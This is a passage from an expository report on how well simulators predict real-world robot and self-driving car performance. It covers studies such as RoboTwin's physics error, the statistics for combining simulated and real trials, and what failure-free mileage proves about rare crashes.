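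Some of the causes were simple mismatches in weight and size. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm knocked it out of place more easily, and an attempt failed if the bin moved more than half an inch. GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated attempts but in only three of nine real ones. Many of the larger objects were also simulated at 0.7 to 0.9 times their real size.

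Errors in the simulator may not explain the whole gap. The simulated trials used an appearance that the policies had seen in training, while the real trials took place in a room that was new to them. The new room might have lowered success even if the simulated physics had been perfect.

The simulated and real scores also both leave out how the language model's delays would affect work with moving objects, such as those on a conveyor belt. The simulator paused while the model was computing, and the real arm held still. The agent's typical real attempt lasted 197 seconds, compared with 38 for Galaxea 0.5 alone.

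A twin can also show which tasks are hard. In another experiment, the researcher trained one policy on real demonstrations and tested it on the real arm, and trained another on simulated demonstrations and tested it in the twin. Across 15 combinations of task and object type, the two policies' success rates had a correlation of 0.86. When the policies failed with familiar objects, they had usually placed the object badly. With new types of object, they more often chose the wrong object or failed to grasp it. Simulated success was about 16 points lower than real success, but the simulated policy had trained on half as much data, so the difference can't be attributed to the simulator.

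### Retesting simulators on a new robot

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* gave three existing simulators a harder test. The researchers matched nine tabletop tasks on a real robot to tasks in each simulator. They then changed the scene's appearance, the objects' positions, the wording of the instructions or the objects themselves. For each policy, task and type of change, they ran five real trials and 20 simulated ones, totaling 1,115 real and 11,800 simulated trials. The table gives the rank correlation between the simulated and real results of five policies.

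| Simulator | Appearance | Layout | Wording | New objects | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | not tested | 0.40 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.575 |
| REALM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

SIMPLER did worst, even when the new-object column is left out for all three. However, the tasks and robot differed from those Li and colleagues had matched, and two of the nine tasks could not be run in SIMPLER. The result doesn't overturn the original findings, but it shows that a simulator's agreement with reality on one setup doesn't automatically carry over when the same software is used on another.

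REALM and VLA-Arena each identified the policy that was best on the real robot in three of the four conditions, and SIMPLER did so in two of three. A laboratory that only wanted to choose one policy would therefore have done about equally well with any of them, even though their average correlations differed.

The researchers argue that a good simulator should also make policies fail for the same reasons as in reality. On the real robot, new objects caused the most trouble, followed by new layouts. REALM reproduced this pattern, while in VLA-Arena new layouts caused far more trouble than new objects. Among the three simulators, those that more closely matched the real causes of failure also ranked policies more accurately, but three simulators are too few to show that one causes the other.

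Training the policies briefly in REALM raised the simulator's average rank correlation with real results from 0.70 to 0.875. Ten demonstrations per task gave the best overall agreement. With 20, the policies became less sensitive to changes such as reworded instructions, and the simulator reproduced their real weaknesses less well than with no training. This supports PolaRiS's finding that a little training helps but a lot is harmful. However, the researchers compared the amounts of training against the same real trials they used to report the improvement, so new real trials might show a smaller gain.

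### A physics error that changed the ranking

A simulator can look right and still get physical contact wrong. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines RoboTwin, a benchmark in which simulated robots perform household tasks. In one trial, a policy put a can in a basket and let go. In one four-millisecond step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although the robot wasn't touching it. The can flew out of the basket and the benchmark recorded a failure.

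The cause was a constant in PhysX, the physics engine. To find the distance between two shapes, PhysX builds triangles and discards any below a cutoff size. In the version that RoboTwin uses, that cutoff was too high, at about 1.7 square centimetres. For the small pieces in a thin basket wall, the calculation therefore stopped early and returned the wrong answer. The engine registered a typical overlap of 21.5 mm between can and basket, although the pieces were typically 15 mm apart in the cases that the researchers traced. PhysX removes an overlap within one four-millisecond step, which for 21.5 mm requires a speed of 5.4 metres per second.

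To confirm this, the researchers built SimuGuard, a tool that records every physics step and can replay a trial exactly. They fed the recorded positions of 20 false contacts into PhysX outside the simulator, and all 20 reappeared. When they lowered the cutoff to the value used in a later version of PhysX, all 20 disappeared, while four genuine contacts remained. The error had also caused failures in RoboTwin's own scripted demonstrations, which are given the exact position of every object.

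The researchers then compared five models in the original and repaired simulators, with 100 trials each, and on a real robot.

| Model | Real successes (of 30) | Successes in the original simulator (of 100) | Successes in the repaired simulator (of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LingBot-VA | 24 | 89 | 98 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 23 | 86 | 98 |
| LingBot-VLA | 21 | 82 | 95 |
| HyVLA | 20 | 90 | 94 |
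| StarVLA | 10 | 60 | 71 |

The repair raised the rank correlation with the real robot from 0.40 to 0.97. The error had reduced all five models' successes, but by different amounts. HyVLA gained only 4 points from the repair while LingBot-VLA gained 13, and these unequal gains moved HyVLA from first place to fourth.

The evidence for the physics error is very strong, but the evidence that fixing it gives the right ranking is much weaker. The top four models are within four successes of one another on the real robot, where the standard error of a difference between two of them is about 3.4 successes. Zhou and colleagues also ran HyVLA another 200 times in the repaired simulator, and it succeeded 196 times. Including those trials raises HyVLA's success rate to 96.7%, which puts it ahead of LingBot-VLA and lowers the rank correlation to 0.87. The real-robot tests also used separately trained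 versions of the models and covered only three tasks, while the simulator tests covered five.

The error also mattered much less elsewhere. On 39 other RoboTwin tasks, LingBot-VA succeeded 721 times out of 780 before the repair and 719 times after it. On another benchmark, RoboDojo, removing the trials that contained contact errors did not change the ranking of the eight models, so its rank correlation with real results stayed at 0.81. Simulators usually overestimate success, but three of the RoboDojo models had a higher success rate in reality than in simulation, including one that succeeded 24.4% of the time in reality and 19.4% in simulation. A developer therefore can't assume that a simulated success rate is an upper limit.

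A crude fix can introduce new errors. Zhou and colleagues left the cutoff unchanged and instead set a limit, throughout each trial, on how fast PhysX could separate overlapping objects. LingBot-VA then did better at putting cans in baskets, but its successes on another basket task fell from 18 to 10 out of 20 because the limit had changed the ordinary contacts that the task needed.

### Learned simulators that turn failures into successes

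Jain and colleagues also tried Ctrl-World, an openly available video model, as a simulator. Its videos often showed made-up outcomes when the robot touched an object, and it clearly ranked policies in the wrong order, with an MMRV of 0.23. They note that video models have done better in narrower settings.

*World Models Dream of Success* (2026), as summarised in *SO-101 Bench*, found that publicly released models often predict success for actions that are known to have failed. One plausible reason is that robot training videos contain many more successful grasps than failed ones, so a video model learns that an object usually rises after a gripper closes near it.

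The effect on a comparison is easy to calculate. Suppose that a simulator shows every real success correctly but turns a share f of real failures into successes. A policy with a real success rate of R then has a simulated rate of

S = R + f(1 − R)

If the video model turns half of each policy's failures into successes (f = 0.5), policies that really succeed 60% and 30% of the time score 80% and 65%. The order is still right, but the gap shrinks from 30 points to 15, and the developer needs about three and a half times as many trials to detect it. The order can change if f differs between policies. Suppose the better policy fails in obvious ways and the model turns only 20% of its failures into successes, while the weaker policy narrowly misses its grasps and the model turns 70% of those into successes. The better policy then scores 68% and the weaker one 79%.

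Physics simulators can have the same problem. In *SO-101 Bench*, the percentage of trials failed on the real robot that succeeded in simulation ranged from 11% for MolmoAct2-SO101 to 63% for the language model agent. The systems ranked the same in simulation as on the real robot, partly because this percentage was highest for the best system and lowest for the worst.

Before relying on a video model, a developer can give it the recorded actions from real failures and count how many of the generated videos wrongly end in success. Testing only on recorded successes would miss this error, because a model that always generated a success would get a perfect score.

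### Where the safety evidence stops

Most of these studies measured whether the robot completed its task. *ManiGuard*, a study of safety in robot manipulation, found that simulation could show which policy was safer but not how unsafe a policy was. Success rates had the same limitation, but it has more serious consequences for safety. A developer can use such a simulator to discard the more dangerous of two policies, but not to establish that the other is safe enough to work next to people.

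Better physics alone would not establish how often a robot causes harm. If a robot causes no harm in 45 real trials, its true harm rate could still be as high as about 6% at the usual 95% confidence limit. Simulation can run enough trials to include rarer events, but the force of a simulated collision depends on settings for mass, contact and control delay that builders often leave at their defaults.

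### What separates good predictions from bad ones

Researchers matched the successful simulators to the robot and scene used in their tests. Reconstruction quality also seems to matter. According to *SO-101 Bench*, *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026) found a correlation of 0.90 between simulation and reality with carefully made objects and scenes, and 0.51 with a default reconstruction. Each correlation used only ten data points. If they were independent, the 95% interval would be about 0.62 to 0.98 for the first and −0.18 to 0.86 for the second, so the true difference could be small.

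Training policies on simulated data can partly make up for less realistic images. In PolaRiS, scenes with plainer graphics still gave fairly good correlations after the policies trained on matching simulated data, although the most realistic version did best. There is no comparable remedy for physics errors that affect some policies more than others, such as the false contacts in RoboTwin. Developers have to look at individual failures to find these errors.

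Comparing papers can't show which of these factors matters most, because the papers differ in robots, tasks, policies and scoring all at once. Experiments that change one thing and keep the rest fixed, such as the repair of the PhysX cutoff, are better evidence, but nearly all of these experiments involve rigid objects on a table. Jain and colleagues say that soft objects and complicated contacts are still difficult for current simulators, so a good result with cups and blocks is little reason to trust a simulator with laundry.

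The choice of policies also affects how good a simulator looks. In the RoboTwin comparison, Pearson's r between the unrepaired simulator and the real robot was 0.94 because StarVLA was far behind the other four policies in both. Without StarVLA, r is 0.10. Including one much worse policy in a test can therefore make a simulator look excellent even if it can't distinguish between the policies a developer is choosing from.

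A simulator that ranked five policies at random would get the order exactly right one time in 120, so the exact ranking in *SO-101 Bench* is good evidence that the twin does better than chance. But a random order of five would produce a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time, and 0.4 or more about 26% of the time. SimFoundry compared only three policies on its three harder tasks, and a random order of three is right one time in six. Its high average correlation over seven tasks is more convincing than any single correlation, although the tasks share many of the same policies and so are not independent tests.

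The real ranking is uncertain. In *SO-101 Bench*, the bottom two policies succeeded in eight and seven of their 45 real attempts. Even if all five measured success rates were exactly right, repeating the real trials would put the policies in the same strict order only about 30% of the time, assuming independent trials. The reported 95% interval for the MMRV, 0 to 0.169, reflects this uncertainty. At the upper end, the average policy would be misordered with another whose real success rate differed by 17 points.

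## How can many simulated trials be combined with a few real ones?

A laboratory that can run only 50 real trials of a robot may be able to run 5,000 simulated ones overnight. The real trials give an unbiased but imprecise estimate of the success rate, while the simulated trials give a precise estimate that is usually too high. A standard statistical correction combines the two by using the real trials to measure the simulator's error. How much this helps depends on how well the simulator predicts individual trials, which is much harder than predicting averages.

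### Correcting the simulator's average

The laboratory runs n paired trials, in which the same policy starts from the same conditions once in simulation and once in reality, and N further trials in simulation only. Let Y be the real outcome of a trial and f the simulated one, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The corrected estimate of the real success rate is

(1/N) Σⱼ fⱼ + (1/n) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

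The first sum runs over the simulation-only trials and the second over the pairs. If the policy succeeds in 70% of the simulation-only trials, and its real success rate in the pairs is 10 percentage points below its simulated rate, the estimate is 60%.

On average, the formula gives E(f) + E(Y) − E(f) = E(Y), which is the real success rate. The simulator's own average cancels, so even a "simulator" that tossed a coin would leave the estimate unbiased. It would make the estimate less precise, though. The two groups of trials are independent, so their variances add:

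Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

Running more simulated trials shrinks only the first term. The second depends on the number of real trials and on how closely the two outcomes in each pair agree.

The cancellation requires both groups of trials to come from the same distribution of scenarios, and the result applies to deployment only if deployment has that distribution too. The laboratory must also pick at random which scenarios to run for real. It must finish adjusting the simulator before it collects the pairs, because tuning the simulator to them would hide part of its error.

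This technique is a form of control variates, an old method for reducing the variance of simulations. A recent version, prediction-powered inference, was developed for cases where a machine-learning model labels a large dataset and people label a small part of it.

### When the simulator makes the estimate worse

Suppose that real success is 60%, simulated success is 70%, n is 50 and N is 5,000. Then Var(Y) = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and Var(f) = 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The variance of the difference is

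Var(Y − f) = Var(Y) + Var(f) − 2ρ√(Var(Y) · Var(f))

where ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated outcomes of individual trials. The 50 real trials alone have a standard error of 6.9 points. With a ρ of 0.7, the correction lowers this to 5.2 points, which would otherwise take about 87 real trials. With a ρ of 0.3, the standard error rises to 8.0 points, so the laboratory would do better to ignore the simulator. At these success rates, the correction helps only if ρ is above about 0.47. Below that, subtracting f from Y adds more noise than it removes.

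The remedy is to multiply the simulated outcomes by a weight λ:

(1/n) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − λfᵢ) + λ(1/N) Σⱼ fⱼ

The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, because λE(f) cancels just as E(f) did. *PPI++* (2023), which introduced this weight to prediction-powered inference, points out that a λ of 1 gives the plain correction and a λ of 0 ignores the predictions. The variance is quadratic in λ. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, differentiated it to find the best weight and the variance that results:

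λ = [N/(N + n)] · Cov(Y, f)/Var(f)

variance = [Var(Y)/n] · [1 − ρ² · N/(N + n)]

The second line can't exceed Var(Y)/n, so with the best weight the simulator never hurts. The table applies both versions to the example.

| Trial-level correlation | Pairs with the same outcome | Standard error, plain | Worth in real trials, plain | Standard error, weighted | Worth in real trials, weighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
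| 0.7 | 85% | 5.2 points | 87 | 5.0 points | 97 |
| 0.5 | 76% | 6.7 points | 53 | 6.0 points | 66 |
| 0.3 | 67% | 8.0 points | 38 | 6.6 points | 55 |

Running more simulations soon stops helping much. With a correlation of 0.7, the 50 pairs are worth 90 real trials if N is 500 and 97 if N is 5,000, and no amount of simulation would make them worth more than 98.

In practice, the laboratory has to estimate the best weight from its own pairs. Luo and colleagues note that using the same pairs for the weight and for the estimate introduces a very small bias, which separate data would remove. An error in the weight can also cost more than the simulator contributes. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, proved that the fitted weight beats real trials alone only if the correlation is above a threshold that depends on n. For normally distributed data the threshold is 1/√(n − 2), or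 0.14 with 50 pairs and 0.35 with 10. (Successes and failures aren't normally distributed, so for them this is a rough guide.)

A laboratory can also choose the precision it wants and calculate how many trials it needs. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) does this for studies in general. For a standard error of 3 points, the laboratory in the example would need about 267 real trials without a simulator, or about 140 pairs with a correlation of 0.7. But it has to guess the correlation first. If a pilot of 20 pairs gives 0.7, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.37 to 0.87, and the number of pairs needed could be from about 65 to 230.

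### Good averages from poor predictions

Robotics papers usually report correlations between the success rates of different policies or tasks, and these correlations can be very high even when ρ is low.

*SceneRig* (2026) reports both kinds of agreement for a system that builds a simulated scene from a single image. The researchers ran two policies on five tabletop tasks, with ten real episodes for each combination of policy and task, and reconstructed every episode in simulation. Real and simulated success rates correlated at 0.92 across the ten combinations, but the outcomes of individual episodes matched only 69% of the time. In the same test, SimFoundry's reconstructions correlated at 0.84 across combinations and matched 54% of the episodes, slightly more than the 50% expected from a coin toss. At the success rates in the worked example, 69% agreement would mean a trial-level correlation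 of about 0.33, and 54% would mean zero.

The paired counts from *SO-101 Bench*, the tabletop-arm study described earlier, show the same pattern. Across the five systems, simulated and real success rates have a correlation of 0.89. But the correlation across each system's 45 pairs is lower: 0.75 for MolmoAct2-SO101, 0.45 for the language model agent, 0.36 for π0.5, 0.28 for Galaxea 0.5 and 0.20 for GR00T N1.7. Even with unlimited simulation, the plain correction would have made the estimate more precise for the first two systems and less precise for the other three. For GR00T N1.7, it would have nearly doubled the variance.

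Chance explains some of this. Suppose a policy has a 60% chance of success in every scenario, and only luck determines which trials succeed. A perfect simulator would also give 60%, but its successes would be unrelated to the real ones, so ρ would be zero. The correction would then make the estimate no better than the real trials alone, because those 50 trials are the laboratory's only evidence that the simulator is right.

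### What the correction has saved in practice

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested the correction on a robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. To reduce the effect of luck, they used the same random seed in both halves of a pair and averaged 20 simulated runs, each starting within a two-centimetre square around the real starting point.

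For a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate and tested on other objects, the trial-level correlation was 0.70. Sixty pairs and 700 further simulations gave a 90% confidence interval 0.16 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. The method needed a little over 25% fewer real trials than it would have taken to reach the same precision without a simulator. The reported variances suggest that a saving of nearly half was possible. The actual saving was smaller, probably because the intervals are guaranteed to be valid for any bounded score and any number of trials, which makes them wider.

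For another policy, a fine-tuned version of π0, the correlation depended heavily on which starting positions were tested. With four positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the method needed about 20% fewer real trials. When the researchers left out the hardest position, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the reduction disappeared. The policy's average real score on the other three positions was 0.98, so there was almost no variation for the simulator to predict.

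Luo and colleagues got much larger savings with a driving simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. For the closest distance to another vehicle at intersections, the correlation was 0.995, and 138 real recordings with 781 further simulations were worth 807 real recordings. The number of simulations limited the gain, since even a perfect simulator can't make the data worth more than 138 + 781 = 919 real recordings. However, the recordings and the simulations used the same driving policy. A new policy that left the recorded path would be a harder test of the simulator.

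For their four-legged robot, the simulator's error in following a commanded speed had a correlation of only 0.07 with the real error. The researchers then used 50 of their 200 pairs to train a model that predicts the real error in each scenario from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, which they estimated was as useful as running 38% more real tests. That figure seems to compare 200 real trials with the 145 pairs that would now give the same precision, and it leaves out the 50 pairs used for training. Counting those, the reduction is only about five trials. Predicting the error in each scenario is more useful when the training data come from elsewhere. In a separate driving experiment, a model trained only on other types of scenario still improved the correlation.

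How the laboratory calculates its confidence interval also matters. In a test where a second simulator stood in for reality, Badithela and colleagues found that intervals based on an estimated variance, as in *Sim2Val*, could miss the true average more often as the number of simulated trials grew.

### Choosing which trials to run for real

Running real trials only on the scenarios that look most interesting in simulation can bias the corrected estimate. In the worked example with a correlation of 0.7, suppose the laboratory runs real trials only where the simulated robot succeeded. Real success in those scenarios is about 17.5 points below simulated success, so the corrected estimate is 52.5% when the truth is 60%. The estimate is too low because the correction leaves out the scenarios where the simulated robot failed but the real one would have succeeded.

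The laboratory can still favour some scenarios if it gives each one a known, non-zero chance qᵢ of a real trial and divides by that chance. With M scenarios in all, the estimate is

(1/M) Σᵢ [fᵢ + ξᵢ(Yᵢ − fᵢ)/qᵢ]

where ξᵢ is 1 if scenario i gets a real trial and 0 otherwise. On average ξᵢ/qᵢ is 1, so the estimate remains unbiased.

Real trials are most useful in the scenarios where the difference between simulation and reality varies most. Suppose that half the scenarios involve rigid objects, for which the difference has a standard deviation of 0.2, and half involve soft ones, for which it is 0.6. Running 12 of 50 real trials on rigid objects and 38 on soft ones, instead of 25 on each, lowers the variance of the estimate by about 20%. A handful of trials is enough to measure a difference that is large but constant. The laboratory doesn't know these standard deviations in advance, so it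 has to estimate them from a pilot. Badithela and colleagues chose their real trials at random and left this kind of targeting to future work.

### When deployment differs from the paired trials

The correction removes the simulator's average error under the conditions in which the pairs were collected. Suppose the simulator overstates success by 10 points in daylight and 25 points in dim light, and the laboratory collects all its pairs in daylight. If half of the deployment happens in dim light, the corrected rate is 7.5 points too high. Simulating 5,000 dim scenes doesn't remove this bias, and the standard error doesn't measure it.

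Badithela and colleagues' own experiment may have had a mild form of this problem. They had no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models, so they took most of their additional simulated objects from another library. With four starting positions, π0's average simulated score was 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the others. The average correction was only 0.005, so the corrected estimate was about 0.78, below the real score of 0.825 on the tested objects. The additional objects may have been harder, even though the researchers had removed those with no counterpart in the real set.

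If the developer knows how common each condition will be in deployment, and has pairs from every condition, it can calculate a separate correction for each and weight the results accordingly. It also helps to look at the individual differences before averaging them. *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (2025) argues that the gap between simulation and reality varies from scenario to scenario, so developers should estimate its whole distribution. An average gap of 5 points could mean 5 points everywhere, or 50 points in a tenth of the scenarios and none in the rest.

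A new version of the policy also needs new pairs, because a simulator can overstate one system's success much more than another's.

If severe failures are rare, 50 pairs will usually contain none, real or simulated. The correction is then zero, and the estimate is just the simulator's failure rate.

### Betting on the next real result

In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, Chen, Mahboob and Weng use simulators to determine how much each real result counts. The simulated results never enter the average.

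The method keeps a running estimate θ of the robot's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1. Before each real trial, a bank of simulators supplies a predicted mean m and variance v, and the method "bets" that the result will fall on the same side of θ as m. The size of the bet is

b = min(1, φ|m − θ|/v)

where φ is a caution setting between 0 and 1. After the trial, θ becomes the average of all the real results so far, each weighted by its bet. Simulators that predicted the result well gain influence over the next prediction. For example, if θ is 0.5, m is 0.6, v is 0.1 and φ is 0.5, the bet is 0.5.

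The method also keeps a notional wealth that starts at 1. A correct bet multiplies it by 1 + b|y − θ|, where y is the real score, and a wrong bet multiplies it by 1 − b|y − θ|. If the bets had no predictive value, the chance of finishing with a wealth of 20 or more would be at most 5%. High wealth is therefore evidence that the simulators are informative, though the researchers warn that this wealth isn't the probability that the estimate beats a plain average.

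The real trials measured how accurately a low-cost robot arm placed a bucket. The "simulators" were abstract probability distributions that had nothing to do with the robot, yet most banks of them gave a smaller average error than plain averaging. This can happen because real results count heavily when θ is far from the predicted mean and hardly at all when it is close, so the estimate tends to settle near the prediction, which helps if the prediction is good. A deliberately skewed bank was ineffective. The evidence is also limited, because the 90 test runs were overlapping windows of 30 trials from the same 119, which amounts to about four independent runs.

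Unlike the paired correction, this method accepts some bias in exchange for lower variance. Chen and colleagues have no guarantee of how closely the practical version approaches the ideal one. The ideal version did best in their tests, but it uses the true mean, which is what the laboratory is trying to find.

### Ranking policies without trusting the simulator

A laboratory that only needs to rank its policies can use the simulator to plan the real trials and leave simulated results out of the evidence. Such rankings are unreliable if people check the results every few trials and stop when a difference looks significant, because they will find too many false differences. Comparing more policies also creates more chances of a false difference, because the number of pairs grows from 3 with three policies to 21 with seven. The usual remedy for having many pairs, the Bonferroni correction, divides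 the permitted risk of error equally among them, so each comparison needs more trials.

*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. It compares each pair of policies with a test that remains valid no matter when the laboratory stops. When one pair is settled, its share of the risk passes to the others. For example, three policies make three pairs, so if a total risk of 10% is split equally, each pair starts with 3.3%. After the first decision the remaining two have 5% each, and after the second the last has the full 10%. The method also chooses which policy to run next, favouring those that are holding up an undecided comparison with a large share of the risk.

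A simulator can set the initial shares, with more going to pairs that look easy to separate. If the simulator is wrong, the laboratory may waste trials, but the chance of any wrong ordering stays below the chosen limit because the tests use only real results. The laboratory has to set the shares before the real trials begin, and those trials must be independent samples from the same distribution of tasks.

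AnyRank and its variants needed about half as many real trials as Bonferroni to reach a complete ranking of four policies from RoboArena, a project that collects real robot evaluations from many laboratories. Simulation seems to contribute little to this kind of saving. In a towel-folding test, AnyRank needed 195 real trials with the help of a video model and 204 without it, even though the model's scores had a correlation of 0.89 with the real ones.

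Policies that perform about equally well still take many real trials to rank. After 5,106 real trials of seven RoboArena policies, AnyRank could rank the best five above the sixth and the sixth above the seventh. It couldn't rank the best five against each other because their average scores ranged only from 40 to 46%. RoboArena's own leaderboard method ranked all seven, but after 2,450 trials it had put the second to fifth policies in a different order.

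## How do self-driving cars move from simulation to public roads, and what does each stage prove about rare crashes?

A few dozen real trials can't correct a simulator for fatal crashes, because they will almost never include one. American drivers travel roughly 90 million miles for every road death. A developer of self-driving cars therefore has to decide whether to remove the human driver long before it can measure the risk of a fatal crash. Developers increase the cars' exposure to public roads in steps and deliberately test rare dangers.

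### From simulation to driverless rides

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, tests in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads, as *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains. In simulation, engineers run new software releases through a library of dangerous situations. They create many of these by driving an instrumented car on a closed track and turning the sensor recordings into scenarios that they can rerun on every later release. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) lists two other sources: hazards that the cars met on public roads and wholly synthetic cases. Waymo also runs "simulated deployments", in which the software drives through recordings of ordinary trips as well as near-collisions.

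Engineers also use the track to check the simulator, by running the same software through the same scenario in both and comparing the outcomes. DGITM's *Use of scenarios to demonstrate the safety of automated road transport systems* (2023), a French government document, recommends doing this for a representative subset of the simulated scenarios and using the mismatches to correct the model. It also favours choosing the details of test scenarios at random, so that developers can't tune the car to a known list. Track comparisons are good for finding errors in simulated braking or steering, but not for checking whether simulated pedestrians behave like real ones, because the pedestrians on the track are dummies.

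On public roads, a trained operator first sits behind the wheel and takes over when necessary. This exposes the car to real traffic at limited risk, but after a takeover, engineers can't observe whether the car would have crashed or braked in time on its own. They can replay the moment in simulation without the takeover, but they have to assume how everyone else on the road would have reacted.

Waymo made its first driverless trip on public roads in 2015, six years after testing began. By late 2020, its cars had covered more than 20 million miles, most of them with an operator, and the company was expanding a driverless service around Phoenix. Such a service can start with a limited area and group of riders, then add riders, cities and types of road. Remote staff can still give a car information when it encounters a confusing situation.

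Before each release, Waymo checks the software against acceptance criteria for the vehicle's design, its driving and the operation of the service. It compares the car's ability to avoid collisions with that of a modeled human driver who is unimpaired and already watching the hazard, which is a harder standard than the average driver. Waymo then sets out the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the car poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo's safety page describes the criteria only in general terms, so a reader can't tell how many simulated or supervised miles are required before the next stage.

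*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a similar scheme from the UN's forum on vehicle regulation, called the multi-pillar approach. Three of the pillars are virtual tests, track tests and tests on public roads. The fourth is an audit of the manufacturer's procedures, tools and safety management, and the fifth is monitoring once the cars are in service.

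In June 2026, the forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their virtual tests are credible and that the car drives at least as well as a competent human. A proposed amendment listed in *ADS* (2026), an entry on the vehicle-rule tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, would require them to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. According to the same entry, a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. For fatal crashes there is hardly an alternative, because a pass/fail road test would take too many miles.

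### What a clean record proves

If each trial has a probability p of failure, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

A thousand trials without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%.

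In 2016, the American research organisation RAND applied this reasoning to road deaths. It counted each mile as a trial and took the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that a self-driving car is no worse than that, a developer would need

n = 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take about twelve and a half years. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

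A fairly safe car would probably fail a test that required it to drive 275 million miles without a death. A car as safe as the average driver has a 5% chance of passing, a car twice as safe has a 22% chance, and even a car ten times as safe has only a 74% chance.

Less severe crashes are more common, so a record without any becomes informative much sooner. The first three human rates in the table are those Waymo uses for the cities where it operates, and the last is RAND's national figure.

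| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Failure-free miles needed to match it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash that sets off an airbag | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |

A small driverless service can therefore produce real evidence about injuries within its first few million miles, but almost none about deaths.

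The same arithmetic explains why a long pilot can miss a defect that later turns up regularly. If a failure occurs once in 10 million uses, the chance of seeing it at least once in 1 million is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

If such a pilot had no failures, that would rule out only failure rates above 3 in a million rides, which is 30 times the true rate. At the true rate, a service that then gave a million rides a week would have the failure about once every ten weeks.

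### Looking for rare dangers on purpose

Simulated miles are cheap, but most of them are uneventful. Importance sampling spends more of them on danger by drawing hazardous scenarios more often than they occur, then weighting the results to undo the exaggeration. Let P(x) be the probability of scenario x in deployment and Q(x) the probability with which the tester draws it. The estimated failure rate over n runs is

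(1/n) Σᵢ 1[run i fails] · P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

A scenario that the tester draws a thousand times too often counts for a thousandth as much.

For example, if another car cuts in sharply on a wet road on one trip in 100,000, and the software crashes in 2% of these cases, there is one such crash per 5 million trips. A tester puts the cut-in into half of 10,000 simulated trips and sees about 100 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.00002/10,000, which is again one in 5 million, with a standard error of about 10% of that figure. The tester would need about 500 million ordinary random trips to get the same precision. Without the weights, the crash rate would appear to be 1%, which is 50,000 times too high.

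The weights are only as accurate as the tester's estimate of how often each event happens on real roads. If sharp cut-ins happen on one trip in 20,000 rather than the assumed one in 100,000, the true risk is five times the estimate, and running more simulations won't reveal the error. The simulator must also model the cut-in itself accurately, including sliding tyres and abrupt driver reactions, and there are few real crashes to check it against.

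Drawing a scenario too rarely causes a different problem. If a road closure occurs on one trip in 100,000 but the tester draws it once in a million, 99% of 10,000-trip tests will contain no closure, and their estimates will leave out that risk. In the remaining 1%, a single crash, weighted by 10 to correct for the rarer draws, would add 10/10,000, or one in a thousand, to the estimate. The method is still correct on average, but no single result is reliable. If the tester never includes closures, even the average is wrong. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey of how test results differ from real driving, explains that repeated success is not evidence about conditions left out of the tests. It adds that tests which share a modelling error are not independent evidence, so a billion runs in one simulator can't be counted as a billion trials in the 3/n formula.

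Testers also use hard scenarios to find out how the car fails. The collision in Fremont and colleagues' track tests came from a scenario that simulation had identified as dangerous. The car braked at first, then kept inching forward while the pedestrian dummy hesitated, and eventually hit the dummy. An engineer can fix that behaviour without knowing how often pedestrians hesitate.

Past crashes are a source of hard scenarios. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the mistakes that people make, but a collection of human crashes will contain few of the mistakes that only software makes.

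### Waymo's record on city streets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, or about 183 instead of about 1,024. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction is 95%, or about 3 instead of 58. Three is a small count, but even allowing for chance, the reduction would be between about 85 and 99%.

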